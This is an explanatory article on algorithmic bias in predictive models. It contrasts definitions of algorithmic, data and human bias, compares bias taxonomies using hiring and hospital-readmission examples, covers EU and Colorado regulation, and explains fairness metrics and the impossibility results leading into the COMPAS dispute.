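# Algorithmic bias as unequal predictive performance, and how it differs from data bias and human bias

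## What algorithmic bias, data bias and human bias mean

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how well, or how justly, a computer system serves different groups of people. The term is most often used about predictive models, which use records of other people to estimate something unknown about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay, a defendant will reoffend or a patient will fall ill. Banks, courts and hospitals act on these estimates. The subject had become a research field by the late 1990s, according to Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. It reached the wider public in 2016, when ProPublica reported that a tool widely used in the United States to predict reoffending was biased against racial minorities.

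Writers use "algorithmic bias" in two senses and often do not say which they mean. Some apply it to any systematic gap in predictive performance between groups, such as men and women or Black and white patients, whatever caused the gap. Others apply it only to bias that the algorithm itself adds. Flawed data can therefore cause algorithmic bias in the first sense, but the bias they cause is a separate problem under the second. As a result, two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether its algorithm is biased.

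### One system from start to finish

The example here is an invented hospital that wants fewer patients readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Since 2012, a US federal programme has financially penalised hospitals with excessive readmission rates, as Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*. Most of the details below come from real models. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four readmission models, including two short scores named LACE and HOSPITAL, and asked at each stage how a hospital could end up serving Black or poorer patients worse.

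The hospital wants to know which patients will need more care. No database records that, so a committee chooses a recorded outcome instead, whether the patient had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is its *label*. This label is only a loose stand-in for need. As Wang and colleagues point out in their checklist paper, readmission measures how much hospital care people use, which depends on insurance, willingness to seek care and what the local hospitals can offer. A patient who relapses and stays at home because she has no insurance gets the same label, "not readmitted", as a patient who recovered. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) uses the term label bias when the recording or meaning of an outcome differs between groups in this way.

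Next, staff pull the records of past patients. Each discharge becomes a row containing the label and a set of *features*, the facts the model uses to make its prediction, such as age, diagnoses, earlier emergency visits, test results and drugs. LACE uses four features and HOSPITAL uses seven. A row may also include race, sex or disability. Like age, these are *protected characteristics*, which means the law restricts unequal treatment based on them.

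Features can be flawed in much the same way as labels. A hospital's own files list every drug a doctor prescribes, while insurance claims list only the prescriptions that patients fill, and Black patients in the United States fill fewer of theirs than white patients do. If the hospital uses its own files as inputs to a model trained on claims, those inputs may differ from the training data more for one group than for the other. Data can also omit some readmissions entirely. The state databases in Wang and colleagues' 2024 analysis miss patients who return to a hospital in another state, and the researchers expect missing records to be more common for disadvantaged patients, whose care is more fragmented. These are all examples of *data bias*, a systematic mismatch between the data and the people or facts they should represent. When the chance of being in the records depends on who people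 are or what happened to them, the bias is usually called selection bias.

Records also contain people's judgements. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* identifies abdominal pain as a feature that can be misinterpreted when a clinician, rather than the patient, codes its severity. A doctor who habitually discounts one group's pain shows *human bias*, which is systematic error or prejudice in judgement. When someone trains a model on her entries, that human bias becomes data bias.

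Then comes *training*. All four models in the checklist paper are logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are a patient's features and the b's are weights. The training procedure searches for the weights that make the predicted probabilities fit the recorded labels most closely, on average, over all the rows. If one group supplies 5% of the rows, weights that suit the other 95% can therefore score very well while fitting the small group badly. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) distinguishes the *learning algorithm* from the *model* it produces from a dataset. When people argue about whether "the algorithm" is biased, they almost always mean the model.

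The trained model gives each departing patient a score, such as 0.23, and someone has to decide which scores call for action. Hospitals that use LACE, a points-based score, usually treat a score above 10 as high risk, though the evidence for this cutoff is mixed. The hypothetical hospital has enough nurses to follow up thirty patients a week, so it sets its threshold to flag about that many. Some flagged patients would never have come back (false positives), and some unflagged patients will (false negatives).

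Finally, a nurse sees the flag and decides whether to phone the patient. In one real readmission programme that Wang and colleagues cite, the score matched actual enrolment for only 65% of patients. Such disagreement may reflect good clinical judgement, but it may also be human bias again. If the nurse takes flags less seriously for some patients than for others, patients with equal scores receive unequal care, even though the model hasn't changed.

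A *predictive system* includes the committee and the nurse as well as the formula. A human choice can have unequal effects without involving human bias. The committee, for example, may have picked readmission simply because the government penalises it. Data can also be an accurate record of an unjust world. If poor patients really do return more often because they cannot afford their medicines, a database that shows this has no data bias in the sense of a mismatch, although a model trained on it will reproduce the inequality.

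### The performance definition

The review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic bias as systematic differences in a model's accuracy or calibration between groups defined by a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. Accuracy depends on how often predictions are wrong, or by how much. Calibration is how closely predicted frequencies match observed ones. Suppose the hospital's model gives 500 men and 500 women a 20% risk of coming back, and 100 of the men and 150 of the women do. The model is well calibrated for the men at that score but understates the risk for the women. Under the review's definition, this difference is algorithmic bias if it is systematic rather than an accident of the sample, even if its cause is unknown.

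Gadhoumi and colleagues take this wording from a 2024 guideline by Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*. A panel of fourteen experts agreed on the guideline over five rounds of discussion and voting. The guideline concerns race, so it defines algorithmic bias as differential accuracy across racial groups. It uses the framework from a 2020 paper by Paulus and Kent, who are also among its authors.

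In that earlier paper, Paulus and Kent used "algorithmic bias" slightly differently, to mean "issues related to model design, data and sampling" that may hurt a model's performance in a particular subgroup. Read literally, that definition refers to the causes of a performance gap, whereas by 2024 the term referred to the gap itself. The newer meaning is practical because an analyst can measure a gap without knowing its cause, but it also makes it easy to measure the gap and then talk as though one had found the cause.

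Paulus and Kent's main purpose was to distinguish algorithmic bias from algorithmic *fairness*. They call a prediction polar if the person concerned would always prefer a score at one end of the scale, and they hold that questions of fairness arise only for polar predictions, where people have competing claims. A patient on a list for a scarce organ, for example, wants the score that puts him ahead, whether or not it is true. A model could predict equally well for everyone on the list, and people could still reasonably object to how it shares out the organs. A patient deciding with her doctor whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, wants to know her true risk because an error in either direction harms her, so an unbiased model is enough.

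In the invented hospital, the same score can be polar or not, depending on its use. If it only helps a patient and her doctor decide whether she should stay another night, both want it to be right. If the hospital uses it to ration thirty nurse calls a week, it is polar. Ladin and colleagues concede that predictions can change from one kind to the other when resources run short, and Paulus and Kent give the example of equations for kidney function, which doctors use both to set drug doses and to rank patients for transplants. The distinction is still worth keeping, because whether a 20% risk means 20% for women is a question of fact, while how to divide nurse calls between groups with different needs also involves values. Paulus and Kent stress that there is no agreed definition of fairness to settle that second question.

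A harder problem for the performance definition is what to measure performance against, which in practice is the recorded label. Suppose that uninsured patients at the invented hospital relapse as often as others but return less often, and the model therefore gives them low scores. Its predictions would match the labels very well but badly underestimate uninsured patients' need for care. Ladin and colleagues warn for this reason that the usual performance measures cannot detect label bias. Paulus and Kent describe a real case, in which an algorithm for finding patients with high health needs predicted their future costs instead. The bias came to light when a comparison based on health rather than cost showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A system can therefore appear free of algorithmic bias when tested against its own label but show plenty of it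 when tested against a better one.

Different groups of researchers now use "algorithmic bias" in the performance sense. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* describes it as less accurate or effective guidance for patients in particular subgroups. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, describe it as systematic performance disparities between patient groups, but they also require that these disparities lead to unfair or harmful outcomes, which brings back some of what Paulus and Kent had tried to exclude.

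### Are flawed data a cause of algorithmic bias, or something else?

The Framingham Heart Study produced an influential score for heart disease risk. Its participants came from one racially homogeneous town in Massachusetts. According to Paulus and Kent, the score can lead doctors to over-treat some ethnic minorities and under-treat others. They count this as algorithmic bias arising from the sample.

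*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023), by contrast, defines algorithmic bias as bias whose source is the model, which can appear "even when the data is free from bias". By that definition, Framingham is a data problem. The statistical procedure worked as it should on the available data, but the records included hardly anyone from some groups, so no procedure could have learned from them how heart disease develops in those groups. The survey also mentions a looser usage, in which an algorithm that amplifies existing inequities counts as biased, and settles on defining algorithmic bias as bias that the model introduces or amplifies. TU Wien Informatics' *Bias in the Web* reports a similar distinction by the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates between data bias, which reflects human influence on the data, and process bias, which comes from system errors.

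For a case that fits the narrow sense one has to hold the data still and change the model. Ladin and colleagues show two models of the risk that patients with prediabetes will develop diabetes, both from the records of about 1.1 million Americans. One leaves out race and systematically underestimates the risk of Black patients, which is about 35% higher than that of white patients. The other includes race, and its predictions for Black patients line up with what happened to them. The patients and the outcomes are the same, so the gap in the first model comes from a decision about modelling. (Whether a hospital ought to use race this way is a separate dispute, and the panel itself had strong reservations.)

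In a smaller example, Alu and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial patients, giving men a lower chance of readmission, and fitted two models to the data. The share of actual readmissions caught differed between women and men by 0.256 with logistic regression and by 0.055 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The second gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence about how the two methods compare, because the tests compared each gap with zero rather than with the other gap, and the random forest was also less accurate overall (70% against 75%).

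The narrow sense of algorithmic bias, meaning what the algorithm adds, is still open to argument. Every prediction depends on some algorithm, so what one algorithm adds can only be judged by comparing it with another. For the diabetes model, the comparison is with the model that used race. The line between algorithmic bias and data bias also depends on what the records contain. If they had contained no column for race, the same gap would have counted as a shortcoming of the data.

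Some people go further and hold that an algorithm cannot be biased at all, because it is mathematics and, like a hammer, can only be put to biased use. Fazelpour and Danks reply that developers always optimise a model for some measure of success, and that choosing one measure over another means treating some errors as worse than others. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, distinguishes where bias is located from who is morally or legally responsible for it, and concludes that bias can arise in algorithm design and model building as well as in data gathering. Under this distinction, saying that the bias in the Framingham score lies in its sample does not excuse whoever applies the score to people unlike those in the sample.

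Conversely, *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) notes that some errors called algorithmic bias are really user errors, such as using a system worldwide when it was designed for the United States.

From here on, "algorithmic bias" without a qualifier means a performance gap along a protected characteristic, whatever its cause. "The algorithm's own contribution" means the part of a gap that the choice of model or training procedure adds when the data stay fixed. Framingham is an example of algorithmic bias, but no one has shown that the algorithm itself contributed to the gap.

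### Definitions that go beyond performance

Both senses so far concern predictions that are wrong for somebody. Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias more broadly, as any systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact from some norm or standard. The norm may be statistical, moral, legal or social, and a system can meet one and fail another. Their running example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. If racism at the university holds minority students back, past records will show them succeeding less often, and a model trained on those records will predict the same for the next intake. As long as the university does not change, the predictions may be equally accurate for everyone. The model then shows no deviation when measured against the records, but it deviates seriously from the principle that students should not be disadvantaged by their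 university's racism.

Birhane's entry defines algorithmic bias even more broadly, as prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust or inaccurate performance *or outcomes*. It also notes that people use the term as shorthand for problems at any step from the first idea to deployment.

| Case | Performance gap (Gadhoumi and colleagues) | Model as the source (*A survey on bias in machine learning research*) | Deviation from a norm (Fazelpour and Danks) | Unjust or inaccurate results (Birhane) |
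|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham score used on groups missing from its sample | Yes | No | Yes, if the norm is equal accuracy | Yes |
| Diabetes model that omits race and underestimates Black patients' risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the norm is equal accuracy | Yes |
| Student model that accurately predicts the effects of a racist university | No | No | Yes by a moral norm, no by the records | Yes |

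The wider definitions cover the last case, which accounts for much of people's concern about these systems. Birhane gives the example of face recognition, where early studies measured accuracy across groups, while researchers have more recently questioned whether anyone should use the technology at all, given how it aids surveillance of the poor. The performance definition can't express that objection, which would still apply if the technology were perfectly accurate for everyone.

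Both definitions are imprecise. Fazelpour and Danks's definition can't be applied until someone specifies the norm, and it includes deviations that harm nobody and involve no protected characteristic. Birhane's definition includes injustice, but an auditor who reports "algorithmic bias" in her sense has not yet said whether the predictions were wrong. Birhane also notes that critics find the phrase too bland, arguing that it makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical side effect for which nobody is responsible.

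### Two older meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has an older meaning in statistics. An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from a sample, and its bias is the average guess over all possible samples minus the true value. An estimator's expected squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance, so adding a little bias can reduce the error if it lowers the variance enough.

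Suppose the hospital has discharged only 20 patients over the age of ninety, that their true readmission rate is 25%, and that the rate for the hospital as a whole is 15%. The share of the 20 who were readmitted is an unbiased estimate of the true rate, but it varies a lot from sample to sample, with a typical error of about 9.7 percentage points. Averaging that share with the hospital's 15% gives an estimate that centres on 20%, which is five points too low. But its typical error is smaller, about 7 points, which is a reason to prefer the biased estimator when the goal is good prediction.

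*Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* gives this practice, the deliberate use of a biased estimator for better predictions, as its most obvious instance of a biased algorithm. The practice has nothing to do with prejudice, and Gadhoumi and colleagues expressly distinguish their definition from it. The two can still overlap, as in the example, where the estimate is better on average but tends to understate the risk of the very old, and age is a protected characteristic. This kind of averaging harms small groups most because it pulls their estimates towards everyone else's. The terminology adds to the confusion, since Ladin and colleagues call the performance gap itself a "statistical bias" and then have to distinguish it from bias in estimates of cause and effect and from discriminatory beliefs.

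*Inductive bias* is the traditional meaning of "bias" in machine learning, as *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) notes. It is the set of assumptions a procedure uses to generalize from the cases it has seen to new ones. A classic example is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits. Every learning procedure needs such assumptions, because any finite set of records is compatible with endless different predictions about the next patient. Basic logistic regression assumes that each feature raises or lowers the risk by its own fixed amount on the scale of s, whatever the other features are. Suppose an extra emergency visit signals serious illness in patients who have a family doctor, but very little in patients who use the emergency department for routine care. A single weight for emergency visits cannot be right for both groups. If the two groups also differ by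 race, the assumption becomes part of the algorithm's own contribution to the gap, even though nobody chose it with race in mind.

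## Classifications of the points where bias enters

A hiring model may work badly for women because it learned from prejudiced managers, because the records included too few women, or because someone chose an unsuitable formula. Recruiters may also misuse a sound model. Since the 1990s, researchers and standards bodies have drawn up several classifications of the points where bias can enter a system. These classifications use different names for many of the same flaws, so it helps to apply them all to the same case.

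Suppose a company has ten years of applications for sales jobs. Each record holds a CV and a manager's decision to hire or reject. The company trains a model to predict that decision and ranks new applicants by the result. Four things have gone wrong:

- The managers rejected some women whom they would have hired as men.
- Few women applied, so the model had little to learn from about them.
- The model gives every career break the same negative weight, although a year spent caring for a parent is no evidence of poor work and a year out after a dismissal may be.
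- Recruiters treat a low score as proof that an applicant can't do the job.

### What each classification sorts by

The earliest of the main classifications comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which examined 17 systems and sorted biases by when they arise. *Preexisting* bias already exists in society or in the people who commission and design a system. *Technical* bias comes from the design itself. One of the paper's examples is a program for matching organ donors with patients that shows the candidates over several screens, so doctors favour those on the first. *Emergent* bias appears only once people use the finished system, for instance because the users differ from those the designers had in mind. Friedman and Nissenbaum called a system biased only if it discriminated systematically and unfairly.

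Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, identify five sources of bias. Like Fazelpour and Danks later, they use a more neutral definition that counts any deviation from a standard as a bias, and they regard some biases as useful. *Training data bias* is in the records. *Algorithmic focus bias* arises when a system uses information it should not use, or leaves out information that would make it more accurate. *Algorithmic processing bias* is in the procedure, as when statisticians deliberately choose a biased estimator. *Transfer context bias* comes from using a system outside its intended setting, and *interpretation bias* from misreading its output.

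Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow the stages of building and using a model. They wanted to replace vague terms such as "data bias" with more specific ones, and the 2021 version of their paper has seven:

- *Historical bias*: the data accurately record a world that leads the model to harmful results.
- *Representation bias*: the data contain too little about some of the people on whom the model will be used.
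- *Measurement bias*: a feature or label is a poor stand-in for what matters, or a poorer one for some groups.
- *Aggregation bias*: one model covers groups for whom the same facts mean different things.
- *Learning bias*: a modelling choice widens a gap. Shrinking a model to save memory can do this, because the smaller model keeps what it learned about common cases and loses the rare ones.
- *Evaluation bias*: the test data or the measure of success hide a gap. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a product could fail badly on them and still score well.
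- *Deployment bias*: people use the model for something other than the problem it was built to solve, or in a way its builders did not plan for.

An earlier version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, had six sources and no learning bias.

Two official documents classify bias by what or who is biased. One is *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), voluntary guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups some fifty narrower biases under three headings. *Systemic* bias comes from institutional practices that favour some groups, and can occur even if no one is prejudiced. *Statistical and computational* bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from errors in processing and modelling. *Human* bias consists of systematic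 errors in thought, by individuals or groups. Schwartz and colleagues chose this scheme because they thought developers were concentrating on datasets and algorithms and overlooking institutions and people.

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, also uses three classes: human cognitive bias, data bias and bias from engineering decisions. Human cognitive bias can cause either of the others, but a broken sensor can also bias data without anyone's prejudice. The European standards bodies CEN and CLC adopted the report under the same title in 2023.

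### The hiring model under all five

Suresh and Guttag discuss a hiring model much like this one, which uses managers' ratings as labels, and classify its problem as measurement bias. The other entries below are the closest fit to each document's definitions, and some are debatable.

| Flaw | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Danks and London | Suresh and Guttag | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
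| Managers rejected capable women | Preexisting | Training data | Measurement | Human, then statistical and computational | Human cognitive, then data |
| Few women in the records | Preexisting or technical, depending on why | Training data | Representation | Statistical and computational | Data |
| One weight for every career break | Technical | Algorithmic processing | Aggregation | Statistical and computational | Engineering decisions |
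| Recruiters over-trust low scores | Emergent | Interpretation | Deployment | Human | Human cognitive |

The classifications agree fairly well about the small sample and the career breaks, but less about the managers and the recruiters. NIST and ISO/IEC put the managers and the recruiters in the same class because both make errors of judgement. Friedman and Nissenbaum separate them because the managers' prejudice came before the system and the recruiters' mistake came after it. Danks and London group the managers' decisions with the shortage of women under training data. Suresh and Guttag criticise a later extension of Danks and London's scheme for this kind of grouping, arguing that "training data bias" covers many distinct problems.

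The managers' prejudice is the clearest example of a flaw that belongs to two classes. It is human bias when a manager rejects a capable woman, and it becomes data bias once the company stores his decision as a label. The same applies to the doctor who discounted some patients' pain. If the manager was following a company custom of preferring people without children, the flaw also belongs to NIST's systemic class.

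The same term can also mean different things in different classifications. For Suresh and Guttag, historical bias arises even when the data are perfectly accurate, whereas NIST uses "historical" as another name for systemic bias, which can include practices that distort the data. NIST classifies societal bias as a kind of systemic bias, while ISO/IEC classifies it as a kind of human cognitive bias. ISO/IEC defines data bias by its effect, as properties of data that, if unaddressed, lead to better or worse performance for different groups. By that definition, even an accurate sample in which only 5% of applicants are women can count as data bias.

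### Choosing a remedy

Suresh and Guttag show why the class of bias matters by writing the process as a chain of functions. Let Y be whether an applicant is suitable, which the company wants to know, and let Y′ be the manager's recorded decision, which stands in for Y. A sampling function s selects the people in the data, and a function t turns Y into Y′. Training then produces a model f, and a function h, here involving a recruiter, turns the model's output into a real decision. Representation bias can be a fault in s, measurement bias a fault in t, aggregation bias a fault in f and deployment bias a fault in h. Repairing one function usually does not fix a fault in another.

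Suppose, for example, that 40% of applicants of each sex are suitable, and that managers hire 90% of the suitable men, 60% of the suitable women and nobody unsuitable. They will then hire 36% of the men and 24% of the women. In records of 100 women, the share hired will typically be about 4 percentage points away from 24%. In records of 10,000 women, it will typically be less than half a point away. Collecting more records therefore gives the company a more precise estimate of the 24% who are hired, not the 40% who are suitable, because more records change s and the fault is in t.

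More data can be the right solution in other cases. Suresh and Guttag pair their hiring example with one about a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. The model improves when she adds more records of women who had heart attacks. Her colleague tries the same approach with his hiring model, but it does not improve. Both examples are hypothetical, but the reasoning holds.

If t is faulty, the remedy is better labels. The company could have several people assess work samples without knowing the applicants' sex. Danks and London suggest another approach, offsetting one bias with another of known size. If the company knew that its managers had recognised suitable women only two-thirds as often as suitable men, it could multiply the women's 24% by 1.5 to get 36%, the same as the men's figure. The two-thirds figure would be hard to establish, though, because the records don't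 contain it.

Historical bias needs a different remedy because the labels are accurate. Suresh and Guttag suggest that it may be possible to over-sample or under-sample the data so that the model learns from a distribution without the historical pattern. Danks and London describe the same approach as choosing a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

One remedy for aggregation bias is a model that treats groups differently, for instance by giving career breaks a different weight for women, but this can conflict with the law. Suresh and Guttag warn that methods which ignore group membership probably won't fix the problem, but they also note in an earlier version of their paper that employers may not legally consider gender in hiring. In such cases, Danks and London see a forced choice between a model that departs from the legal standard and one that departs from the statistical standard. Using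 a better feature, such as the reason for the break, might avoid this choice if applicants were willing to disclose it.

### Assigning responsibility

Which class a bias falls into often depends on what the developer said the system was for. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh. If its makers intended it for the whole United States, its failures elsewhere in the country count as training data bias. If a car designed for American roads fails in Britain, where people drive on the left, that is transfer context bias, unless its makers meant it for worldwide use. Similarly, if a vendor trains a hiring model on sales staff and a client uses it to pick engineers, whether the fault looks like the vendor's or the client's may depend on how the vendor advertised the model.

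The European Union's AI Act of 2024 attaches legal duties to several of these classes. It treats systems for recruiting and selecting staff as high-risk. Under Article 10, the provider of such a system, usually its developer, must examine the training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The provider must also address labelling and the assumptions about what the data measure, where measurement bias arises. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the place and setting in which the system is meant to be used. Under strict conditions, providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias.

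The requirement for representative data would not rule out the prejudiced managers' decisions, which could form a complete and representative record of how the company hired. The duties to examine the data for bias and to state what the labels are supposed to measure are more useful here. Article 10 does not cover the over-trusting recruiters, but Article 14, on human oversight, addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

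As adopted, the Act applied these duties to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and widening the permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias. The original date and wording therefore need checking against the outcome of that proposal.

US federal law instead classifies discrimination by treatment or outcome. Schwartz and colleagues (2022) distinguish disparate treatment, where a decision treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a group. Under federal guidelines on employee selection, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate was evidence of adverse impact. If the hiring model recommended 24% of women and 36% of men, the ratio would be two-thirds, which is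 below that threshold whether the managers or the formula caused the gap. Schwartz and colleagues add that comparing groups may miss discrimination against disabled people, since a test can screen out one person because of her disability even if disabled applicants do as well as others overall.

Colorado has tried to regulate the systems directly through a 2024 law, SB 24-205, which sought to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination but never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law, SB 26-189, is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes, though many of the new duties concern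 information.

The Chinese-language news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes how the law divides those duties. Developers must tell the organisations that use their systems about the intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. An employer that uses such a system must notify applicants beforehand. If the outcome is adverse, the employer must explain the decision within 30 days and tell the applicant how to ask for a human review. If a system leads to a discrimination suit under state law, the developer and the user share liability according to fault, but the developer is liable only if the user kept to the intended purpose. The attorney general enforces the law itself, and individuals cannot sue under it.

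People can also correct wrong data about themselves. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan. In the hiring case, a right to correct data would help an applicant whose CV the system had misread, but the applicant could not use it to change the records of the managers' old decisions, because those records are about other people and accurately show what the managers decided.

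How strictly Colorado will enforce the law is unclear. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI challenged the old law in April. Later in October, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the draft rules kept the January date. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considered too vague for businesses to plan around. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave the deadline as 1 January.

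### Do the classes overlap too much to locate a cause?

The people who drew up these classifications admit that they overlap. Danks and London say that their sources "sometimes blur together", and Suresh and Guttag say that theirs are not mutually exclusive. ISO/IEC warns that a system is likely to have several sources of bias at once and that an analysis aimed at one is unlikely to uncover them all. An auditor who blamed 60% of the hiring gap on data bias and 40% on human bias would be talking nonsense if both figures included the managers' decisions. (Dividing a gap numerically requires separate methods, with assumptions of their own.)

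Even when the classes of bias don't overlap, the records may not show which one applies. The company's 24% hiring rate for women could also have arisen if managers hired 90% of suitable applicants of either sex, but only about 27% of the women were suitable because previous employers had given them less training (90% of 27% is about 24%). If the CVs don't mention training, the whole dataset could be the same, and so could the model. The flaw would then be historical bias instead of measurement bias, and blind reassessment of the applicants would not close the gap. To tell the two explanations apart, the company needs evidence from outside its hiring records.

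The classes are best used as a checklist of questions, not as measurements. Suresh and Guttag intend theirs as a structure for thinking through possible problems, and they deliberately omit a table of remedies to avoid suggesting that a general set of solutions exists. Danks and London likewise say that their taxonomy guides the search for a response. An auditor of a hiring system who worked through either list would have to ask who made the labels, who is missing from the data and what recruiters do with the scores. Overlap between classes does little harm in a checklist, since at worst the auditor asks the same question twice.

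That reply is convincing for deciding what to investigate. It is less useful to a Colorado court dividing liability between a vendor and an employer, because the court needs to know what each did and how much it mattered. Trying a remedy can supply some of that evidence. Extra records of women improved the heart attack model, which gave the researcher reason to think that a shortage of data had been part of the problem. Her colleague had reason to examine his labels after adding records of women did nothing for the hiring model.

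## Measuring a performance gap between groups

To look for a performance gap, an auditor compares a model's predictions with what happened, separately for each group. Besides the false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), the auditor counts the true positives (TP), people with the outcome whom the system flags, and the true negatives (TN), people without it whom the system passes over. Four common measures are ratios of these counts:

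- *False positive rate*: FP / (FP + TN), the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags.
- *False negative rate*: FN / (FN + TP), the share of people with the outcome whom it misses.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV): TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- *Accuracy*: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all predictions that are right.

Medical papers often report sensitivity (one minus the false negative rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate).

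Measuring calibration, the match between predicted and observed frequencies, requires the scores themselves, not just the classifications made by applying a threshold. Some tools give scores from 1 to 10 instead of probabilities, so there is no predicted frequency to check. For these tools, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines a score as well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome regardless of group.

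The performance gap on a measure M is the absolute difference between the two groups' values, |M₁ − M₂|. For example, false positive rates of 10% and 25% give a gap of 15 percentage points. The absolute value doesn't show which group has the worse figure, so an auditor also has to report that.

### Why the measures conflict

Paulus and Kent give an example with two groups of 100 patients. In group A 20 patients have the outcome, and in group B 30 do. The first two columns below show the results of a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both groups. The third shows what happens if flagged patients in group B must have the same risk of the outcome as flagged patients in group A, while the test stays about equally good at distinguishing patients who have the outcome from those who don't.

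| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same meaning of a flag (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 16 | 24 | 27 |
| False negatives | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| False positives | 16 | 14 | 27 |
| True negatives | 64 | 56 | 43 |
| PPV | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |

When the error rates are equal, a flagged patient in group A has a 50% risk and a flagged patient in group B has a 63% risk. A doctor who treated the two flags alike would ignore a real difference. Lowering the threshold for group B brings the risk among its flagged patients down to 50%, but the test then wrongly flags 39% of the healthy patients in group B, compared with 20% in group A.

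No cleverer test design would avoid this conflict. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system catches pN(1 − FNR) of those with the outcome, where FNR is the false negative rate. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones on average. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR), in an equation that Chouldechova published:

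FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so that group's false positive rate must also be larger, unless the system produces no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated as probabilities within each group, people with the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x that of people without it. If the scores are calibrated, a group's overall average score equals its base rate:

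(1 − p)x + py = p

If x = 0.1, y must be 0.6 at a base rate of 20% and about 0.77 at a base rate of 30%. Only x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction, satisfy the equation for both base rates. So a system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks in her head.

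### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of this conflict concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Race is not an input. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

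For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They then used names and dates of birth to match these people to criminal records up to 1 April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

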